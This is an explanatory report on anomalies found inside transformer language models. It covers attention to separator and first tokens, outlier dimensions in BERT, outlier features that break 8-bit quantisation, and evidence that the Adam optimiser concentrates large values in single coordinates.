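# Glitch tokens, attention sinks and massive activations: anomalies in language models that held up

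## Tokens, attention and activations, and what it means for a finding to hold up

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts in small steps until the predictions are good. Engineers don't choose these numbers and can't tell what the model does by reading them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by examining what happens inside trained models.

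In 2023 and 2024, people exploring language models without a theory in mind found three oddities. Glitch tokens are pieces of text that a model fails to repeat on request, or that disrupt its output in some other way. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. Massive activations are a handful of internal values thousands of times larger than the typical value around them. Other researchers have since found all three in many more models and worked out much of what causes them, though they still disagree about some of it. A fair number of other findings from this kind of exploration did not hold up when someone checked them.

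### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, though the details of the design vary between model families. Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights, is a good example. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe its architecture in full in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, on the grounds that later families such as Qwen and Mistral adopted much of it.

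A tokenizer, which is a program separate from the network, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Llama 3 8B has 128,256. The sentence "Herons eat fish." might be cut into "Her", "ons", " eat", " fish" and a full stop. The network then receives five row numbers in a table, not the letters.

That table, the embedding, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors start random, and training adjusts a token's vector mainly on texts that contain the token. A token that hardly ever occurs therefore keeps a vector close to its random start. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found such vectors for rare characters from scripts with little text online, and attributed them to infrequent updates. Most glitch tokens are such under-trained tokens.

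The five vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 64 of them in Llama 2 7B, in which attention blocks and feed-forward blocks alternate. No block replaces a vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{H}_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, with one row per token, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the function the block computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. An activation is a single number in the stream, at one token and one coordinate. The heron sentence has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 activations at each depth.

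RMSNorm, in the formula above, rescales a vector before the block works on it. The older rule, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean and then divides by its spread. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction was dispensable, dropped it, and got comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time. *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained networks, gives the definition in full, here with the learned scale written as $\gamma$:

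$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x})_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}\;\gamma_i$$

$D$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, the rule reduces to $\sqrt{D}\,\mathbf{x}/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert$, so every vector comes out with the same norm and no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 for Llama 2 7B. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1000) becomes roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2). The huge entry shrinks to a moderate size, and the other entries nearly vanish from the block's input. The stream still contains the 1000 because the rescaling applies only to the block's copy.

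Attention is the one step at which information can pass from one token to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. For each token $i$ a head computes three short vectors: a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. It then scores every pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

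$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. $M$ is the causal mask. It equals 0 where $j \le i$ and minus infinity where $j > i$, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, no token can attend to a later one. The output $\mathbf{o}_i$, a weighted average of value vectors, goes through one more matrix and into the residual stream. (Llama also rotates queries and keys according to their position in the text, which the formula leaves out.)

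A token's attention weights must sum to one, however poorly the available tokens match its query. If " eat", the third token, has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for "Her", "ons" and itself, its weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Lowering all three scores by ten doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The first token can attend only to itself. For "Her", the sum has a single term, so its weight is 1 in every head of every layer. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues note, the attention block then reduces to the same linear map for every prompt. Later tokens can't change the vectors of "Her", but they can all attend to it, whereas only " fish" itself and the full stop can attend to " fish".

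The feed-forward block handles each token separately. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the normalised vector, it computes

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot (\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h})\big)$$

Two matrices each project the vector into a space typically three or four times as wide. One projection passes through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The two projections are then multiplied entry by entry (written $\odot$), and a third matrix brings the product back to the original width. An input that produces large values in both projections can therefore produce a very large output.

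After the last block, the model applies one more RMSNorm and then the unembedding, a second table with one vector per vocabulary token. Each token's score for the next position is the dot product of its vector with the final state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. To repeat a token, a model therefore needs a usable vector for it in both tables.

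### Looking without a hypothesis

Open-ended inspection means looking through a trained model's weights, activations or outputs without a hypothesis fixed in advance. *How I think about my research process*, a guide for interpretability researchers on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, separates exploration from testing. The only aim of exploration is to gain information. Testing begins once a researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would bear on it. For example, a researcher who asks what changes in a language model during chat training is exploring. The claim that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in the marker that ends a turn is a hypothesis, because evidence could show it to be wrong.

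In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue for exploratory research because tests only compare hypotheses someone has already thought of, and in a young field the right one may not be among them. A physicist in the 1800s who compared existing theories of the Sun's energy, for example, would have missed nuclear physics. They add that metrics can also mislead, and cite their own work in which summary numbers looked promising until someone inspected the results by eye.

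Language models produce so many activations that some will look unusual by chance. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token in the residual stream after each of its 32 layers (a layer is one attention block plus one feed-forward block), or about 537 million in total. A coincidence with odds of one in a million would turn up more than 500 times.

A famous brain-imaging study shows how testing many places at once can produce false findings. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They searched 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides tissue. At a threshold that pure noise should pass about one time in a thousand, 16 voxels appeared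 active, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none did, even at much looser thresholds. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues also warn against selecting the voxels with the strongest effect and then reporting the strength of that effect from the same data. They allow a loose threshold for choosing where to look, provided that the actual test uses separate data. The same rule suits searches for anomalies in a language model.

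*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early Google language model, with its weights set at random so it had learned nothing. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its layers achieved some accuracy. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. Other cases are harder because the effect is large compared with chance, and can be detected only by comparison with a random network, where the effect is just as large.

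Chance is an unlikely explanation for massive activations, since the largest values can be ten thousand times the median. Olah and Jermyn would call this a signal of structure, a pattern so striking that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. They argue that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells would count as a discovery even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things without reporting them. But they add that the structure must not come from somewhere else. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that matter to a network produce handsome images that mostly reproduce the picture.

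The more serious danger is fitting a story to a real pattern, which can happen however impressive the pattern is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations often fit the same behaviour equally well, partly because large networks contain redundant pathways, each sufficient on its own to produce it. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), many current interpretability findings also rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

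### Existence, cause and purpose

A finding can be divided into three claims, each of which can be true or false independently. The claim of existence is that the phenomenon occurs beyond the model and prompts where it was first noticed. Researchers can settle this by counting cases across enough models, with a sensible control. The claim of cause is that something identifiable in the training data, weights or architecture produces the phenomenon. Counting can't settle this, so researchers have to change a value, a weight or a design choice and see whether the phenomenon changes with it. The claim of purpose is that the phenomenon serves some function in the model.

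Research on massive activations shows that finding an anomaly, testing whether it matters and explaining how it arises can be separate steps. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) first recorded these values in a range of models and mapped where they occur. They noted that this didn't show whether the values mattered or were redundant, so they overwrote them and measured the effect. In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues published a detailed account of how the weights produce such values.

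Claims about an anomaly's purpose are the easiest to get wrong. If a trained model collapses when someone deletes a value, its later layers depend on that value. That doesn't show that language models in general need such a value, because one trained differently might manage without it, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report models that do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found that between 47% and 54% of the claims it examined used wording that suggests a stronger causal result than their methods could support. The figure is rough, partly because seven language models that repeated the ratings agreed only moderately. The paper also measures what a reader skimming an abstract might take away, which can differ from what the researchers believed.

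In this report, a finding held up if others reproduced it in other models and interventions support a causal explanation of it. The explanation need not cover purpose, so attention sinks can qualify even though researchers still argue about what they are for. A finding dissolved if it disappeared, or lost its meaning, under a control, a new dataset or a rerun. Sometimes only the interpretation dissolves. For example, a pattern may be real but also appear in an untrained network, in which case it is not evidence of anything the model learned. A pattern that many people have reproduced but nobody has explained is in neither class for now.

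## 2019 to 2022: attention to separators and outlier dimensions in BERT

Researchers found phenomena related to attention sinks and massive activations years before either had a name. Most of them were studying BERT, which differs from Llama in several ways. BERT is trained to fill in masked words instead of continuing a text, so it has no causal mask and every token can attend to every other. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the input. It applies LayerNorm to the residual stream itself, whereas Llama normalises only a copy. Each LayerNorm ends by multiplying every coordinate by a learned scale and adding a learned bias. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 768 coordinates per token. Every input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage of text.

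### Attention to the separator

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues studied what BERT's 144 attention heads had learned about grammar, starting with where the heads attended. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model, each with two separators. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, which would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Early layers favoured the classification token, and late layers favoured full stops and commas. A second version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so it was probably not an accident of one training run. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) also found heavy attention to separators and punctuation, in copies of BERT trained further on particular tasks.

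Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, because a token that did so should attend broadly, and the separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the head's function doesn't apply. Clark and colleagues speculated that the separator serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

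To check, they computed how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, this gradient becomes very small for the separator, so attending to it a little more or less makes almost no difference to the output.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how a head can attend heavily to a token and take almost nothing from it. If $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix, and $a_{ij}$ is the token's attention weight, the token contributes $a_{ij}\, f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ to the head's output $\mathbf{y}_i$. The length of the vector therefore matters as much as the weight. A token with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than one with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2 (0.2). The separators'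 contributions, measured this way on data from Clark and colleagues, were small. The higher a separator's weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

Short vectors also account for the gradient result. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{y}_i} \cdot f(\mathbf{x}_j)$$

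so a short vector makes for a small gradient. The two tests are therefore not fully independent evidence for the no-op reading. Both also only measured the model, without forcing any head to attend elsewhere.

*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) concluded that attention maps describe what a head does locally but can't show which of the original input words it draws on, because a vector deep in the network mixes information from the whole input, whatever token it started from. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of earlier research, concluded that the functions of BERT's special tokens were "not yet well understood".

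### Forty-eight weights out of 110 million

Pruning shrinks a network by setting weights to zero, and BERT can lose 30% to 40% of its weights this way without much harm. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found a few weights whose removal does harm the model. They searched the last LayerNorm of each layer for dimensions whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean, and kept those that met this test in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two of these outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Zeroing their scale and bias in all 12 layers changes 48 weights.

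BERT's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, or from about 10 to about 93 in perplexity, assuming natural logarithms. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two random other coordinates instead, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws. Most random weights are of ordinary size, so a stricter test was to zero the 24 largest biases anywhere in these LayerNorms, along with their scales. That also changed 48 weights, but the loss rose only to 3.42. The damage therefore depends on the large weights being at the same coordinate in layer after layer, as well as on their size.

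Kovaleva and colleagues then tested copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Zeroing both dimensions lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points depending on the task, while zeroing random pairs lowered them by about one point at most. But when they zeroed the two dimensions before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The finished model depends heavily on these dimensions, but a little more training is enough for it to perform nearly as well without them.

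The phenomenon also appeared in models other than BERT-base. Removing 48 weights from RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85. GPT-2, which predicts the next word as Llama does, was much less sensitive to losing a single coordinate. Disabling one raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, though disabling six raised its perplexity more than 300-fold. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Removing two outlier dimensions lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing random pairs left it at 84.5%.

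Rogers was an author of both papers, so this was not a fully independent replication. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) provided a better one in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. They worked separately and started from the activations, looking for the coordinate with the largest or smallest value in each vector. In RoBERTa they found the same two coordinates as Kovaleva and colleagues, 77 and 588. In BERT-base they found coordinate 557 instead, but Kovaleva and colleagues had noticed that copies of BERT-base from different sources have their outliers in different places, so the specific number is not meaningful.

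### One coordinate can decide a similarity score

Outlier dimensions also distorted other people's research. A common way to compare two word vectors is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Each coordinate adds one term to the cosine similarity of two vectors, so a very large coordinate can outweigh the others. The vectors (1, 2, 100) and (2, −1, 100) have a similarity of 0.9995. Without the third coordinate, they are at right angles and their similarity is 0.

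*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was 0.885, and one coordinate accounted for 76% of it. In two older kinds of word vector, no coordinate accounted for more than about a tenth.

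Timkey and van Schijndel largely undermined two earlier interpretations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its spread. Earlier studies had taken the high similarities as a sign that word vectors lie in a narrow cone, and other results had suggested that the last layers retain less information about word meaning. After the adjustment, similarities in the late layers matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as those in the middle layers, or better.

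They also found that zeroing a dominant coordinate in one late layer barely changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. Kovaleva and colleagues reported substantial damage in *BERT Busters*, but they zeroed their coordinates in every layer. When they did so only in BERT's last layer, they saw little damage too. A coordinate can therefore dominate a similarity score in one layer but have little effect there on the model's predictions.

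### Position or frequency

Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that the dominant coordinates responded strongly to the first position in the text and to the full stop. These responses suggest two possible causes of the outliers, both of which had supporters. One is position, and the other is token frequency, since the full stop is one of the most common tokens.

Luo and colleagues argued that the outliers come from position embeddings. BERT's learned vector for the first position has its lowest value at coordinate 557, as do 96.6% of the token vectors in later layers. In RoBERTa, nearly all position vectors peak at coordinate 588. They proposed that LayerNorm spreads the extreme value to other positions. Its scale and bias are the same for all tokens, so if training sets them to keep the coordinate large at one position, it becomes large at every position, and the residual stream carries it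 to later layers.

To test this, they trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position vectors. Only the version with position vectors developed outliers. But the other version had no way to tell word order, and its perplexity was 354.0 against 4.3. A model that bad may lack outliers for many reasons. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed parts of BERT's input embeddings, including the position vectors, and concluded that the distortion in later layers did not come directly from those embeddings. Editing a trained model can't rule out that position vectors started the process during training.

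Puccetti and colleagues argued that token frequency explains the outlier dimensions. In BERT, the size of a token's value in these dimensions correlated with how often the token occurred in the training data, far more strongly than in random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also did the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in early layers, but removing the dimension did the most harm near the output.

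They then trained three copies of a smaller BERT from the same random start but on differently prepared text, and tested each on MNLI:

| Training text | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without its most harmful outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

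Flattening the frequencies nearly removed the effect, which supports the frequency account. But this experiment has a milder version of the flaw in Luo's. The replacements turn the text partly into noise, and Puccetti and colleagues concede that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The separator alone does not easily explain the second row. That text had about a tenth as many separators, and removing one of the two outliers became harmless, but removing the other did far more damage than before.

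Puccetti and colleagues also found no outliers in a protein-sequence model or an audio model, which they attributed to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. An image model did have outliers, and zeroing two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They took this as further evidence that the training data matter. But image models of this kind don't read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it is unclear what token frequency would mean for them.

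Neither account fully prevailed. Puccetti and colleagues allowed that both mechanisms might operate, since each of the two models had one outlier that did its damage in the middle layers and another that did so near the output. Position vectors can't be the general explanation, because Llama also has very large activations but adds no position vectors at its input.

### Joining the attention to the dimensions

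By 2021 some researchers suspected that the odd attention and the odd dimensions were connected. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) reported that the outliers made BERT difficult to run at 8-bit precision and that they tended to occur at separator tokens. Its analysis suggested that a feed-forward block writes a few extreme values into the residual stream, and that these values produce extreme query-key scores in certain heads of the next attention block, causing most tokens to attend to the separator.

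Puccetti and colleagues tested part of such a chain. On a heat map of attention, a token that nearly every other token attends to appears as a vertical stripe. When they zeroed BERT's outlier dimensions for a single example, the stripes in layer 10 vanished. For 1,500 further sequences, they instead reported a positive correlation between a token's values at the outlier coordinates and the attention it received. They found no such correlation for random coordinates.

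This intervention suggested that the attention patterns depend on the outlier dimensions, but it didn't test a causal account of both. Zeroing those dimensions wrecks BERT, which might disrupt its attention patterns for other reasons. The experiment also didn't show why training would produce such dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues left open whether BERT fails without them because its heads can no longer focus on the special tokens.

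*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) used the no-op idea to explain the outliers. It argued that heads learn to leave the residual stream unchanged, and that the large values arise because softmax, residual connections and LayerNorm make this hard. Puccetti and colleagues had attributed the outliers to skewed token frequencies in text rather than to the architecture. *Quantizable Transformers* changed the architecture so that heads could leave the residual stream unchanged more easily, and the resulting models predicted about as well and were much easier to quantise. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) credits *Quantizable Transformers* with linking outliers to attention heads, although Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed a link in 2021.

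The link between outlier dimensions and token frequency also held up, though in a different form. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern models push predictions towards frequent tokens. BERT had shown the opposite effect, predicting frequent words more often after Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the BERT experiment disabled the dimensions in every layer. The 2025 paper also distinguishes outlier dimensions, which are extreme for most inputs, from massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens.

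In the models with a causal mask that researchers studied later, heavy attention again depends on position and falls on the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that this token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium.

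## From 2021: outlier features break 8-bit quantisation

The outlier dimensions in BERT became a practical problem once engineers tried to make language models smaller. A model with 175 billion weights fills 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. Quantising the weights alone saves memory, but to use the fast 8-bit multiplication that many chips offer, a program must also quantise the activations, which contain the outliers.

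### One large value coarsens all the others

The most common scheme, absmax quantisation, scales a set of numbers so that the largest lands on 127 or −127, then rounds each one to an integer:

$$q_i = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{127}{\max_j |x_j|}\,x_i\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{127}\,q_i$$

The program stores the integer $q_i$, and the model computes with $\hat{x}_i$ in place of $x_i$. For the vector (0.2, −0.7, 1.5, 60), one step is 60/127, or about 0.47, so every value below about 0.24 in size becomes zero, and the vector comes back as (0, −0.47, 1.42, 60). Without the 60, one step would be about 0.012 and the other three numbers would come back almost unchanged. At 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so one step is about 8.6 and every value except the 60 becomes zero.

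In 2021, Bondarenko and colleagues found that converting BERT's weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on the GLUE tasks from 83.06 to 71.03. Converting only the activations lowered it to 70.25, while converting only the weights left it almost unchanged at 83.23. They then quantised every activation except one kind at a time. With all activations at 8 bits, accuracy on MNLI was 42.67%. Leaving the sum of the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream unquantised raised it to 82.56%, and doing so in just two late layers raised it to 81.24%. Leaving out any other single kind of activation gave at most 50.35%. The feed-forward block adds a few extreme values to this sum, so no scale works well, because one wide enough for the outliers rounds the small values away and a narrower one cuts the outliers off.

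An obvious remedy is to give each coordinate its own scale, but that is slow. A matrix product adds up one term per coordinate. If all coordinates share a scale $s$, it can move outside the sum:

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,(s\,q_j) = s \sum_j W_{ij}\,q_j$$

If all coordinates share one scale, the chip can add up integers and rescale once at the end. With a different scale $s_j$ for each coordinate, it has to rescale each term before adding it. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a compromise in which groups of coordinates share a scale.

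### LLM.int8()

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in much larger models that predict the next word. They first gave each token's vector and each column of the weight matrix its own scale. These scales can be factored out of the sum, so they add little computation. But the outliers occur at the same few coordinates in most tokens, so most vectors contain at least one, and a separate scale per vector doesn't help.

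They defined an outlier feature as a coordinate that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because, in experiments, handling every value above it separately stopped the loss from quantisation. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature, which means that only the growth from that count is a finding.

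In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in just six coordinates. When Dettmers and colleagues set such coordinates to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the largest attention weight, averaged over heads and tokens, fell from about 40% to about 20%. When they zeroed seven random coordinates instead, perplexity rose by 0.1% and the largest attention weight fell by at most 0.3%. Researchers had already found the same contrast in BERT.

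Their remedy, mixed-precision decomposition, splits each matrix product in two. If $O$ is the set of coordinates that contain a value above 6, the program computes

$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} \approx \underbrace{\sum_{h \in O} \mathbf{X}^h\mathbf{W}^h}_{\text{16-bit}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{S}\cdot\sum_{h \notin O} \mathbf{X}^h\mathbf{W}^h}_{\text{8-bit}}$$

where $\mathbf{S}$ undoes the scaling. About 0.1% of the coordinates go through the slow 16-bit part. The table gives perplexities on web text for models that Meta had trained at several sizes:

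| Method | 125M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale for the whole matrix | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, a scale per token and weight column | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted text worse than the 2.7-billion one, but adding the decomposition made it as accurate as it was before quantisation. On OPT, a family of models from Meta, the method kept full accuracy up to 175 billion parameters, where 8-bit quantisation without the decomposition gave answers no better than guessing. The method also let the largest OPT model run on a server with eight consumer graphics cards, which could otherwise hold only the 66-billion version. Below 6.7 billion parameters, the extra steps can make a model slower than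 it is at 16 bits.

### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues also reported that outlier features spread abruptly as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. In *llm int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) recalled pitching the paper at a conference as a story about outliers that "radically change what transformers learn and how they function".

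The evidence for a sudden change at that size is weak. Dettmers and colleagues noted that the spread looks smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, and that the number of outlier features rises steadily as perplexity falls but not as size grows. Their ten models also came from three organisations. The only one with about 6 billion parameters was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model was Meta's. The jump is therefore between two models of similar size that different groups trained with different software. The table above doesn't show a clean threshold either, because plain absmax did the most harm to the smallest model.

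Quantisation badly damaged OPT-175B, but BLOOM-176B, a model of similar size trained by an open research collaboration, lost little. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the difference in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, keeping the architecture the same and varying a few training choices. Then they converted weights and activations to 8 bits and measured average accuracy on eight tasks.

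Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduced the damage from quantisation. Accuracy dropped by 1.36% with weight decay at 0.001 and by 0.09% at 0.1. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient behind each update, eliminated the drop at 0.001. The number format used in training also had an effect. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with coarser steps. With weight decay at 0.01, quantisation reduced accuracy by 1.73% in a model trained in fp16 and not at all in one trained in bf16. This fits the results for the larger models, since OPT-175B was trained in fp16 and BLOOM-176B in bf16.

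These differences are small, and one variant scored about 0.7% higher after quantisation, which suggests a fair amount of noise. A full training run with the best settings gave stronger evidence, producing a 52-billion-parameter model that averaged 77.31% before quantisation and 77.39% after it. On three of the tasks it lost 0.01%, while OPT-66B had lost about 42%. The cause of OPT's loss is less clear. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't vary the architecture, and none of the bad settings they tried caused a loss nearly that large.

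They also looked for outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues had defined them, and found none in any of their 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4.2 turned up six, all in the variant trained in fp16 with weight decay of 0.01, apart from the one in a 410-million-parameter model that they had used to set the threshold. But when they instead counted coordinates more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, most models had some. The fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had seven, yet quantised well. So these models still had unusually large coordinates, but not large enough to do much harm at 8 bits. A fixed cut-off such as 6 can't separate harmful outliers from harmless ones, because the typical size of an activation varies between models.

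*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found many values above 6 in a model with only 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 somewhere in a batch of 128 texts. This criterion is looser than the one in *LLM.int8()*, but the result shows that models don't need billions of parameters to have large coordinates. Outlier features are real and common, and existing models depend on them, but the claim that model size alone causes them has not held up.

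### Why a single coordinate?

Elhage and colleagues were puzzled that the large values are concentrated in single coordinates, a more basic problem than their size. Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it through full matrices. Apart from a small effect of LayerNorm, rotating the whole stream, and the matrices to match, would therefore give exactly the same outputs from completely different coordinates. Nothing in this design gives coordinate 308 a special role. A large feature should point in some arbitrary direction and spread over all the coordinates. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would then contribute about 2.8 to each.

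To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the deviations with the square of the variance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^4\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^2\big]^2}$$

The average runs over the coordinates of one token's vector. If the coordinates have no special role, their values should look like draws from a normal distribution, for which $\kappa$ is 3. $\kappa$ approaches the number of coordinates when one coordinate is much larger in magnitude than the rest. In the 200-million-parameter model, $\kappa$ was far above 3 across the layers, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

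They then tested possible causes. One was LayerNorm's per-coordinate scales, so they trained a model with a single shared scale and no mean subtraction. The outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Another was rounding error in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they randomly rotated all the matrices of the trained model, its loss barely changed.

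Next they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was about 3. When all blocks shared the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed. When each block had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished in those coordinates too. The outliers seem to arise only when many blocks work in the same coordinates.

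That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspect. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, Adam therefore turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a move of equal size along both axes, while SGD moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis, which is the same direction as SGD. Adam's path, unlike SGD's, therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, frames this as an experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. SGD gives the same model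 as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Elhage and colleagues had suspected Adam by elimination and said that they could not conclusively show it was the cause.

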